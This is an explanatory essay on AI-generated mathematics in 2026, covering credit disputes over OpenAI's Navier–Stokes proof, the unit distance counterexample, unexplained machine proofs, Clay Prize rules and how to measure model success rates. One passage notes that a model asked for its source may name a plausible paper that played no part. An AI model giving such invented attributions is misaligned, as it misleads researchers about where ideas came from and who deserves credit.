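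A search for earlier versions of a theorem can start with special cases. Someone who proved the theorem in three dimensions, or with a weaker bound, usually explained what was known at the time, and later papers citing that work show how far others got. The next step is to look for equivalent statements, which may come from another field and use its vocabulary. Language models are useful for this because they can match statements that share few words, but someone still has to read each paper they suggest.

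The search also has to cover the main lemmas. Two of the ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026 were new theorems that relied on other people's recent ideas, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. One improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in very high-dimensional spaces. Its central argument had appeared in a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator, but the manuscript presented it as OpenAI's own. The other was the first example of a group that is not "sofic", which roughly means that finite groups of permutations cannot approximate it closely. The proof's key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

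OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on the problems' main result for at least a decade, and it corrected this wording after the complaints. Miller believes the company deliberately ignored earlier work and that this points to research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, is also critical, but he thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit the ideas behind the non-sofic group, and he blames the publicity. The missing credit shows that the search was inadequate, but not that anybody hid a source on purpose.

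Specialists found these overlaps within days, using published papers. If OpenAI had shown them the manuscripts earlier, it could have corrected the claims before announcing them. But a company racing a competitor may be reluctant to consult specialists, because that takes time and means trusting them with an unpublished result.

The model is little help in tracing its sources. During training, each passage of text slightly changes a huge number of numerical settings, and nothing links those changes to the passage's author. When the model later writes a lemma, the output doesn't show whether the idea came from one paper, many papers, or new reasoning. If asked for a source, the model may give a plausible one that played no part. Logs can show which papers an agent opened during the work, but not what the model had already learned in training.

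### The announcement of September 2026

All these difficulties came together in the dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0,

where u is the velocity, p the pressure (divided by the density), ν the viscosity and f an outside force. Without the viscosity term νΔu, they become the Euler equations.

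The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether fluid motion that starts smoothly can break down, for instance by reaching unlimited speed in a finite time. Its official description lists four statements, and proving any one of them is enough. Proving A or B would show that motion with no outside force always stays smooth, while proving C or D would show that motion under a smooth outside force can break down.

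Statement C is hard to prove by writing down a flow that breaks down and using the equation to calculate the force that would cause it, because this force usually becomes infinite or jagged too. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa built flows from an infinite cascade of layers. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was too rough. By 2023 they had used this method to show that a version of the Euler equations can break down.

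Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used both Claude and OpenAI's Codex to work on making the force smooth. They described this as a personal collaboration. They obtained a proof for the Euler equations on 15 August, and a week later they had checked it in Lean. They planned to spend some weeks making it readable before publishing it.

OpenAI announced its proof of statements C and D on 8 September. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the effort began on 1 September, after the company heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI used an internal model it had been training since 28 August. Groups of agents received different versions of each open Millennium problem, and they could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

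OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that the Euler equations can break down with no outside force. The company then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It switched them to a further trained version of the model when one became available, and used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

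The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean proof. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the work on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6–10 million at OpenAI's public prices. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the Lean code compiled as expected. The dispute is therefore about where the ideas came from and how OpenAI behaved, not whether the theorem is true.

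### What Buckmaster alleged

Late on 7 September, Buckmaster and Alpöge published their results on Euler and related equations, and Buckmaster posted a statement about his dealings with OpenAI.

By his account, he wrote to a mathematician at the company on 3 September because of the rumours. He confirmed that he and Alpöge had a result but did not describe the method. On 6 September he spoke twice with Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical research, and another OpenAI mathematician. They first told him that the model had simply been given the problem statement. As they talked, he learned that a whole team had been involved, and that the team had tried easier problems first and had begun only after news of his work reached OpenAI.

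Buckmaster found OpenAI's choice of problem suspicious. He knew of almost nobody else who was trying to settle the prize problem with a smooth outside force, and he did not think a model would arrive at that approach within days from the problem statement alone.

He had also been putting drafts into Codex throughout the project. He asked whether the model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He says OpenAI did not answer the question about training.

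Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI proposed that he write up its proof without Alpöge, and that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge's name removed. Buckmaster also says that when he threatened to go public, he was asked why he would ruin his career.

In the same statement, Buckmaster wrote that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether it had used his data, and was not accusing anyone. Some reports went further. *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, an AFP story in The Straits Times, reported that he had accused OpenAI of copying the pair's approach. Later in September he went further himself, telling NPR there was a lot of circumstantial evidence that "they" had known more than they let on. He added that "they" could mean the agents.

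### How OpenAI answered

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Bubeck also denied, at a press briefing, using the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt the models. OpenAI credits Buckmaster and Alpöge with priority for the Euler equations with an outside force.

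OpenAI was less definite about training in its first announcement. The company thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified" data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The Indian Express' *Navier-Stokes problem* points out that removing identifying information need not remove a person's ideas. So even if nobody accessed specific user data, the model could still have trained on the pair's work.

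The two sides also disagree about how similar the proofs are. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the approaches appeared to be different, and that Buckmaster disputes this. Scientific American reports that the Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, while Bubeck says the model's Euler proof used a totally different method.

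On authorship, Washenko (2026), in *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, reports that Bubeck disputes that he asked for Alpöge's name to be removed. OpenAI says it offered the pair a joint announcement and gave Buckmaster the option of leading a rewrite of its proof. It says that making Alpöge the same offer was difficult because he worked for Anthropic, and that he was unwilling to talk anyway. Both sides agree that OpenAI treated the two men differently, but they disagree about what Bubeck said.

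### What the evidence establishes

Both sides agree that OpenAI started after hearing a rumour connected with the pair's work, but nobody has established how detailed the rumour was. Altman referred to rumours on the internet, but Peter Woit writes in *A Modest Proposal* (2026) that he could find no public rumour as early as 1 September. Another account that Woit cites describes third-hand private messages. If OpenAI heard only that somebody had solved a Millennium problem, it would have learned just that the problem was worth trying, whereas a mention of outside forces would have revealed an important part of the strategy.

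The similarity of the methods is weak evidence of copying. Statements C and D are in the official problem description, and OpenAI says it assigned every version to some group. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method, so the agents could have found it online or the model could have learned it in training. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on that work. Their proofs would probably look alike in some respects even if OpenAI had never seen the pair's drafts.

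It is harder to rule out that the model was trained on the drafts. Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d'avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* reports that OpenAI trains on conversations from individual accounts unless the user opts out, but not on those from business accounts. The pair had their Euler proof before OpenAI began training the new model, so the drafts could have been in the training data. The dates don't show that they were, or that they made any difference if so. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) found no evidence that the model was trained on the pair's private work.

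Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper behind the non-sofic group, has a similar complaint. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Thom and a colleague had spent months discussing related problems with ChatGPT. After the August release, he asked OpenAI whether those conversations had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while it worked. Sellke replied that this did not happen. Thom now considers the answer misleading, because he thinks it covered only direct access.

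Thom had turned off training on his conversations on 29 June, but that setting does not cover earlier ones. He was surprised that the model took the same route he had, since most researchers favoured another. However, part of that route was in his published paper, so the similarity cannot show that the model learned it from his conversations. He does not claim proof, and has asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial.

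OpenAI announced a conclusion about the Navier–Stokes case without explaining which records it searched or who searched them. The question was still unresolved in November, when Im (2026) judged the concerns plausible in *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research*, while noting OpenAI's denial. Im also explains why the law may not help much. Copyright protects the wording of a draft but not its ideas, and a court might decide that a researcher who gave a secret to an AI service had stopped keeping it secret. The service's terms may allow it to keep and use what people type. The US Federal Trade Commission could still act over a misleading privacy promise.

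### Records that would let an outsider check

Better records could answer most of these questions. The table compares what each type would show with what OpenAI disclosed in its announcement.

| Record | What it could show | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Dated prompts | Whether anybody suggested the method to the agents | A description of the prompting; it says it offered to show the pair all the prompts |
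| Agents' messages and tool logs | When the main idea first appeared, and which papers the agents had opened | Totals, including 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes |
| Access logs for user data | Whether an employee or agent opened the pair's sessions | A denial |
| Training data records | Whether the drafts, or data derived from them, went into any version of the model | That it could not rule out de-identified data |

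An auditor would also need the researchers' dated drafts. The auditor could look in them for unpublished details, such as an unusual lemma or a mistake, and search for those details in the training data and the agents' messages. A match would be much stronger evidence than a shared general method. The auditor could work under a confidentiality agreement, so OpenAI would not have to publish other users' conversations.

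Finding no match would not be conclusive, because de-identification or rewriting might have changed the text. Outsiders without the records can sometimes test whether a passage was in the training data by checking whether the model can tell the original from several paraphrases. But they need access to the model, which OpenAI had not released, and recognizing a passage does not show that the model used its ideas.

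Woit wants mathematicians to require details of the agents, prompts, dates and training data with every AI-generated result, much as experimental scientists describe their equipment. One reader objected that a Lean proof is easier to check than most mathematics, and that nobody asks human authors to make their inspiration reproducible. Woit replied that the purpose was to let mathematicians understand and use the new methods. The objection is sound about correctness, but a Lean proof doesn't show who had the idea first.

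The same standard would apply to other laboratories. Another reader complained that Alpöge had not released prompts or transcripts for his own results with Claude, including the Hadamard matrices and the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI helped set up after the dispute has also called for details of how AI systems obtain their results. OpenAI's October release provided a little of this detail, with summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 of the 372 groups of results, according to Hindustan Times. These may help readers follow the main ideas, but a summary leaves out most of what an auditor would need to trace a source.

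In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) warns that mathematicians may start hiding their work to stop AI companies from taking it, as some did before journals made publication the way to claim a result. Secrecy would also make later disputes harder to settle, because there would be fewer public drafts to compare. A researcher who wants to keep a draft private can at least publish its hash, or digital fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the proof. If a dispute arises, the researcher can release the draft, and anyone can confirm that it existed when the hash was published.

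## How a correct result becomes understood and accepted

Once a theorem has passed the checks described so far, mathematicians know that it is true and probably new. They may still not know why it is true, and until they do, they cannot easily apply its ideas to other problems. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) divides the route from an open problem to settled knowledge into five stages.

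| Stage | What people do | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Find a proof | Much faster in many cases |
| Verification | Confirm that the proof is correct | Much faster in many cases, partly through autoformalization |
| Exposition | Explain the proof so that others can follow it | Mixed |
| Acceptance | Referee the result, digest it and build on it | Automatic filters may save referees time, but cannot replace them |
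| Canonicalization | Work the result into textbooks and the standard theory | Least open to speeding up, in Tao's view |

AI-written explanations have clean grammar and formatting, but they often dwell on trivial steps and rush through the new ones. Tao expects this to improve, but he also worries about explanations that are too smooth. In a human-written paper, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows where the author struggled, and so where the reader should slow down. Tao came to understand the analyst Jean Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling through his difficult papers.

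Canonicalization is the slowest stage and, for Tao, the most valuable. Mathematicians replace the first proof with a better one, state the theorem in its natural generality and connect it to related results. AI models learned their mathematics largely from the results of this work. If proofs arrive faster but the later stages do not speed up, proofs will pile up at every step, which Tao calls "proof indigestion".

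### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample that settled a 1946 question about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The counterexample went through the first four stages within weeks.

If n points lie in a row, spaced 1 apart, they give n − 1 pairs at distance 1. Paul Erdős got more pairs from a square grid. The steps (1, 8) and (4, 7) both have length √65, because 1 + 64 = 16 + 49 = 65. With changes of sign and order, there are 16 steps of this length, so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65, and shrinking the grid turns that distance into 1. The number 65 gives many steps because it is 5 × 13, and both primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Each new prime of this kind doubles the number of steps, so 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 gives 32. But longer steps need a larger grid, and the number of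 pairs grows only like n^(1 + c/log log n) for a constant c, with an exponent that falls towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above a fixed number larger than 1, but OpenAI's model found arrangements that do.

A rough calculation in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on Tao's blog What's new, shows how. The grid points are the numbers a + bi with a and b whole. Adding further algebraic numbers, such as √5, gives a system of higher degree D, in which each element has D whole-number coordinates. Every element is still a complex number, and so a point in the plane. Let the squared length of the steps, m, be a product of t primes, each of size about T. In a favourable system, m breaks into about Dt prime factors that form Dt/2 mirror-image pairs, and choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^(Dt/2) steps of length √m. Taking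 all the elements up to a suitable size requires about n = T^(Dt/2) points, so the number of pairs at this distance is roughly

n · 2^(Dt/2) = n^(1 + log 2 / log T).

Erdős kept D at 2. He could then get more points only by using more primes, which have to get larger, so log 2 / log T shrinks towards zero. OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and let D grow, so the gain never shrinks.

Unique factorization can fail more and more badly as D grows, which would cancel the gain. To prevent this, the proof uses Golod–Shafarevich towers, infinite sequences of number systems in which each contains the one before and the failure stays limited.

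### The version that people checked

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, published a shorter proof that they had checked themselves. Kallel and El Louadi report that it appeared on the day of the announcement. They name five authors, but the paper has nine. OpenAI had asked for help beforehand, which helps explain the speed. Daniel Litt, one of the nine, recalls that OpenAI's mathematicians asked him to check the proof and that he spent the following weekend on variants of it. The announcement came on a Wednesday, so he had seen the proof by the week before.

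The nine also simplified the argument. The model had used many primes at once, but Will Sawin noticed that one is enough, and the published example uses the prime 101. The whole proof takes only a few pages, and a reader who has taken a graduate course in algebraic number theory can follow it. Victor Wang, another author, thinks people might have been less willing to check a longer proof.

They traced the main ingredients to earlier work on other problems. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument to find special elements in a number system, after a suggestion by Philippe Michel and Kannan Soundararajan. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had shown how to build the towers so that chosen primes split completely at every level. Melanie Matchett Wood objects that the model's paper did not properly cite such work. Colleagues assume that a human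 author who leaves out a source did not know it, but a model has in some sense been exposed to all of this literature in training.

The reviewers agreed that the result was important but disagreed about how much it taught them. Timothy Gowers would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal in the field. Thomas Bloom suggested that some people in the field might be a little disappointed, because a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed powerful new geometric tools, while the counterexample introduced none. He still thought it showed that number theory had far more to offer discrete geometry than people had suspected. Wood believes that the same experts could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying it, if anyone had thought to bring them together and ask for one.

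Gowers suggests making such judgements more precise by measuring the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. Here the hints might be to look for a counterexample, generalize Erdős's grid, and try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. The first hint helps more than its length suggests, because almost everyone believed the conjecture. Even so, Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and much shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem about distinct distances. If so, that also helps explain why nine people could digest the proof so quickly.

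### What other mathematicians did with it

The first explicit version gave an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) raised it to 1.014 by sharpening every step. Within a week, contributors to online forums had raised it further, often with ChatGPT's help. The highest value in *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a public record of such bounds, is 1.0358, listed as unverified. The best upper bound has been 4/3 since 1984, and Sawin showed that this general method cannot give an exponent above about 1.243.

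*Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a 14,831-line formal proof in Lean, which came after the human proof. The Lean version assumes two theorems from the earlier literature on towers, and the team compared its statements of them with the original papers by hand. Lean has therefore checked the new argument, but not the two theorems it relies on.

Anthropic's model Mythos then found a construction that gives a weaker bound but uses less number theory. In his post, Tao puts all three constructions into one framework, so OpenAI's proof no longer seems to come from nowhere. Erdős adds primes and keeps the degree fixed, OpenAI's model keeps the primes fixed and increases the degree, and Mythos increases both together. Tao remarks that somebody could easily have found the Mythos construction first and then improved it to OpenAI's.

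The method also works on other problems. In *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (2026), Bloom explains a related counterexample to the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The conjecture roughly says that a finite set of numbers must produce nearly as many different sums, or different products, as possible. Such reuse is good evidence of acceptance. The argument will take longer to become canonical, since textbook authors first have to settle on its best form.

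### A proof that nobody could yet explain

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis went through the stages in a different order. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day, before anybody could explain it in full. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, Levent Alpöge said that a full written argument would be extremely long, that he had not yet mastered all the mathematics involved, and that he planned to write it up properly. According to International Business Times, Alpöge said that he steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

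The number theorist James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood Claude's proof. In HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich explains how believing a theorem differs from understanding it. A mathematician usually reads a paper line by line to decide whether to believe it, and by the end should also deeply understand why the theorem is true. Claude's proof gave Kontorovich good reason to believe the theorem, but he still has to work to understand why it is true.

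Nobody can read 17 million lines of Lean, but that length is a poor guide to how long a good explanation must be. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines. The two papers that completed the original proof fill about 130 pages, though they rely on a large earlier literature. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the Riemann hypothesis, expects that simpler proofs exist.

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations lies between these cases. Its written version is 166 pages long, and Gamburd, writing soon after its release, believed that nobody had read all of it. He distinguishes such unread proofs from unreadable ones, which no person could work through in a lifetime. He expects AI systems to produce unreadable proofs before long, because a proof checker rewards a valid proof whether or not people can follow it. But work done with AI can still be explained to people.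 Tristan Buckmaster explained the main ideas of his and Alpöge's AI-assisted work on fluids to Tao in half an hour on the telephone.

### What the Clay Mathematics Institute requires

A correct proof is not enough to win a Millennium Prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) contains rules that its board approved in September 2018. Before the institute will consider a solution:

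- a qualifying outlet must have published it, normally a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute;
- at least two years must have passed since then;
- the solution must have won general acceptance among mathematicians around the world.

The institute may judge acceptance by looking at papers and books by independent researchers, discussion at conferences, and other awards. If it then decides the solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area.

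Code and a note on a personal website do not start the two-year waiting period. Even a journal paper published in December 2026 could not qualify before December 2028. The institute can relax its conditions on where a solution is published if experts advise that the solution is probably correct.

The rules do not mention AI or proof assistants. They allow awards to one person, several solvers or a solver's heirs, but do not specify whether someone who directed a model counts as the solver. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize.

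Another clause lets the institute name earlier authors in the citation, or include them in the award, if a solution depends crucially on insights they published. For Navier–Stokes, this could benefit Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose published method both teams used.

### AI proofs in journals

Some AI-generated proofs have passed peer review. In late May 2026, Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* reported that five leading journals had accepted papers based on proofs by Axiom's system, AxiomProver, with more under review. A researcher gives AxiomProver a problem in ordinary language. The system translates the problem into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step. Human mathematicians then write a conventional article to go with the code.

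The report does not name the journals, so readers cannot look up what the referees checked or how hard the theorems were. Acceptance by five journals shows that AI-generated proofs can pass peer review when people explain them, but it is no evidence that a journal would accept the code alone.

### How mathematicians judge machine-made concepts

A theorem comes with a proof, but mathematicians judge a definition, a conjecture or a general method by whether people reuse it, what it explains, and whether experts in the area adopt it. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) proposes a similar standard for results. It describes mathematics as the search for a minimal framework of concepts from which people can rebuild what they know, and considers a result interesting if it belongs in that framework. According to the paper, AI models do not yet choose their own questions and definitions as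 mathematicians do.

This ability is hard to test for in advance. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) says that finding good conjectures and definitions is at least as important as proving theorems, but offers no concrete proposal for measuring how well AI does it. Gamburd describes a test suggested by Peter Sarnak, in which a system with no outside data or theory is asked whether a conjecture of Srinivasa Ramanujan is true. Mathematicians later proved the conjecture with a large body of abstract theory, and Sarnak expects the system to fail because it would have to build much of that theory for itself. But if a system succeeded without building any theory, people would learn only that the conjecture was true, not why.

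Older programs could already produce many concepts. One called HR applied fixed rules to existing definitions. For example, counting a number's divisors and then requiring exactly two defines the primes. Most combinations of such rules give dull concepts. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) extends this approach by having a system learn which concepts are worth developing. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) gives AI agents a task with a known answer, which is to formulate two definitions of the Euler characteristic and relate them. For a solid such as a cube, the Euler characteristic is the number of corners minus edges plus faces, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and it is the same for every solid without holes. The task tests whether a system can rediscover a valuable concept, so even a perfect result would not show that it can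 find a new one.

Two cases from 2026 involve new ideas. One is the technique behind the unit distance counterexample. Cosmin Pohoata named it "vertical amplification", in contrast to Erdős's "horizontal" method of adding primes. Tao adopted the terms in his post and pointed to another application, by Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues. The technique meets all three standards because people have reused it, it explains how the old and new constructions are related, and experts use its name. Mathematicians had already used number systems of growing degree to build codes and sphere packings, so the technique was not wholly new.

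The other case comes from *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026), which applies similar number systems to another problem in geometry. The acknowledgements credit GPT-5.6 Pro with the decisive new idea, a particular lattice that improved the exponent from 4/5 to the best possible value, 2/3. This is strong testimony about where the idea came from, but its use in one paper does not yet make it a shared concept.

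That is one clear case of adoption, though of a technique rather than a definition or conjecture. A person had to notice that the technique was general and name it.

### Whether an unexplained proof is complete

Tao suggests, as a rule of thumb, that authors should publish a result only if they can show that they could give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it, with proper credit. He regards a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if it has been formally verified.

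William Thurston wrote in a 1994 essay that mathematicians should measure their success by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly". On this view, a verified proof that nobody understands has not yet achieved its main purpose. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) goes further and holds that even a sound AI proof has value only insofar as it stimulates work by human mathematicians. Eugenia Cheng makes the point in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* by saying that flying a helicopter to the top of Everest is an achievement but is not mountaineering.

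A correct proof can be useful even if nobody understands it. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only by assuming the Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge's theorem covers those functions, so the guarantee now holds without any assumption. Many other theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis no longer need to.

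Another argument for Tao's view concerns trust. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that people come to rely on a theorem because others have read, doubted, simplified, taught and used it, and that long, unreadable verifications could never earn such trust. Kallel and El Louadi defend part of this, since trust still depends on readers. The certification of the Riemann proof shows that those readers need not follow the proof itself. Trust still came from a social process, but people examined the statement and the tools instead.

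In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies to a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners and objects to the whole demand for understanding. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that the standards for understanding have changed before. Mathematicians accepted symbolic calculation after geometric construction, and later accepted proofs by computer. They routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not digested, and the classification of finite simple groups is too long for any one person to absorb fully. Nguyen therefore sees a verified machine proof as another tool that mathematicians can build on and later interpret as a community.

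His examples show that mathematics can manage without any one person understanding everything, but not that it can manage when nobody understands some essential part. Different specialists understood different parts of the classification, and Gamburd notes that people devised the strategy for the computer proofs of the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture and could explain it. With an unexplained AI proof, there might be nobody who can explain even the strategy. Mathematicians can still use the result to prove later theorems, but the proof gives them little help with a problem that needs a new variation of its method.

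Much of the disagreement is over the word "incomplete". Wolfgang Haken, who helped prove the four-colour theorem, distinguished a proof, which is a finite sequence of logical steps, from a demonstration, which a person reads. In Haken's terms, the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis is a complete proof, but it had no full demonstration when Alpöge released it.

Tao's rule makes sense for journals, whose readers expect to learn something from a paper, but it would be a poor rule for deciding whether to release a proof at all. Alpöge could not have given the talk that Tao describes in November, but once he had posted the code, specialists who know the parts he had not mastered could start trying to explain them.

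## Measuring how often a model succeeds

A correct, new and well-explained theorem shows that an AI system succeeded once. Anyone deciding whether to use the system also needs to know how often it succeeds, because every failure costs money and may take an expert days to recognize.

Most of the public evidence consists of successes. In his Congress essay, Tao complains of severe reporting bias, because laboratories announce successes but not failures and often leave out how many attempts they made, how much computing power they used and how much people helped. For the ten results of August 2026, for example, OpenAI estimated that finding all the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its public prices. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out on the day of the release that the company had not said how many other problems it had paid to attempt without solving them. The blogger thezvi reports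 in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that OpenAI's Noam Brown confirmed the company had tried other major problems and failed, but gave no number. The announcement would look the same whether the model had solved ten of 12 problems, a success rate of 83 per cent, or ten of 1,000, a rate of 1 per cent.

### What a success rate needs

A success rate is the number of problems solved divided by the number tried. To interpret it, a reader needs:

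- a list of problems that nobody changes after seeing the results;
- a rule for what counts as solved, and the name of whoever applies it;
- the number of attempts at each problem;
- the computing power and human help that went into them;
- the outcome for every problem, including the failures.

Attempts matter because they add up quickly. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem each time it tries. If the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k tries is

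1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is 19 per cent for four tries and 64 per cent for twenty. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so it gains less than this. Extra tries also help only if somebody can pick out the correct answer. A program can do that for a Lean proof or a Hadamard matrix, but for twenty proofs in prose an expert may have to read all twenty.

First Proof, in which mathematicians test AI systems on their own unpublished problems, had most of these difficulties in its first batch, in February 2026. Anyone could take part, and the organizers neither enforced rules nor graded the answers. OpenAI writes in *First Proof submissions* that its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented. For some problems, they submitted the best of a few attempts. OpenAI admitted that this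 was not a properly controlled evaluation.

The scores were just as unsettled. The same ten problems could give two, five, six or ten, depending on the model, the help it received and the judge. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, OpenAI first thought that at least five of its ten answers were probably correct, then at least six, and mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six. When the organizers tested public models, the models confidently offered proofs of all ten problems, but only two were correct.

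Failures are useful for more than calculating a success rate. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that scientists had a sensible reason not to publish failures, because finding a record of a failed attempt used to take more work than repeating it. Language models can now search such records easily. A mathematician choosing a problem could learn a lot from knowing which ones a strong model had tried and where it got stuck.

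### The October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unnamed internal model on GitHub. One gives a method for multiplying two n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, down from the previous record of about n^2.37. Another proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, the closest anyone had come to the Riemann hypothesis until the full proof six weeks later.

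OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. Counting families therefore gives a better idea of how many problems the model made progress on than counting manuscripts does.

Unusually, OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it had tried, which was about 4,000. That allows a simple calculation:

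372 / 4,000 = 9.3 per cent.

Not every family solves its problem, however. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 per cent of them and special cases for another 27 per cent. That makes about 234 full solutions and 100 special cases, and

234 / 4,000 ≈ 5.9 per cent.

Neither percentage reliably measures how often the model succeeds, mainly because employees chose which results to publish. Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) reports that they picked the results that seemed especially important, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the manuscripts as those the company judged significant enough to publish. The model may have solved other problems that nobody thought worth writing up. If employees had left out one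 full solution for each one they published, the true rate would be 11.7 per cent instead of 5.9.

Errors in the manuscripts would lower the success rate. More than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, and OpenAI withdrew three within days. The calculation also divides the number of families by the number of problems, but the two don't match one to one. One family might answer two of the 4,000 problems, or its main result might be something the model proved while working on a problem it never solved.

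OpenAI's figure for computing power has a similar limitation. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. This figure covers only published results and leaves out unsuccessful attempts. If every attempt took three hours, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing for each family it published. The real figure could be higher or lower, depending on how long the unsuccessful attempts ran.

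The most impressive part of OpenAI's account is how few attempts it says the model needed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the company said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The exceptions included the result on the zeta function. The blogger thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, says the prompt told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. If so, 9.3 per cent is close to the model's success rate on a first try, with no mathematical hints. Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the Riemann proof, told Scientific American that people should treat the single-agent claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. Engadget also notes that OpenAI did not give the computing time for individual problems, although its advisory group had asked for details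 of computing costs.

Leech and colleagues compare the October rate with a rate of 45 per cent from an earlier OpenAI announcement. They do not report which problems the earlier rate covered or how OpenAI decided whether a problem was solved. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* that the company had announced more than 100 solutions in September, but calculating a rate also requires the number of problems attempted. A drop from 45 to 9 per cent would mean that the model had got worse only if both rates were based on the same problems and the same rule for counting them as solved. A list of 4,000 problems may contain a larger share of very hard ones.

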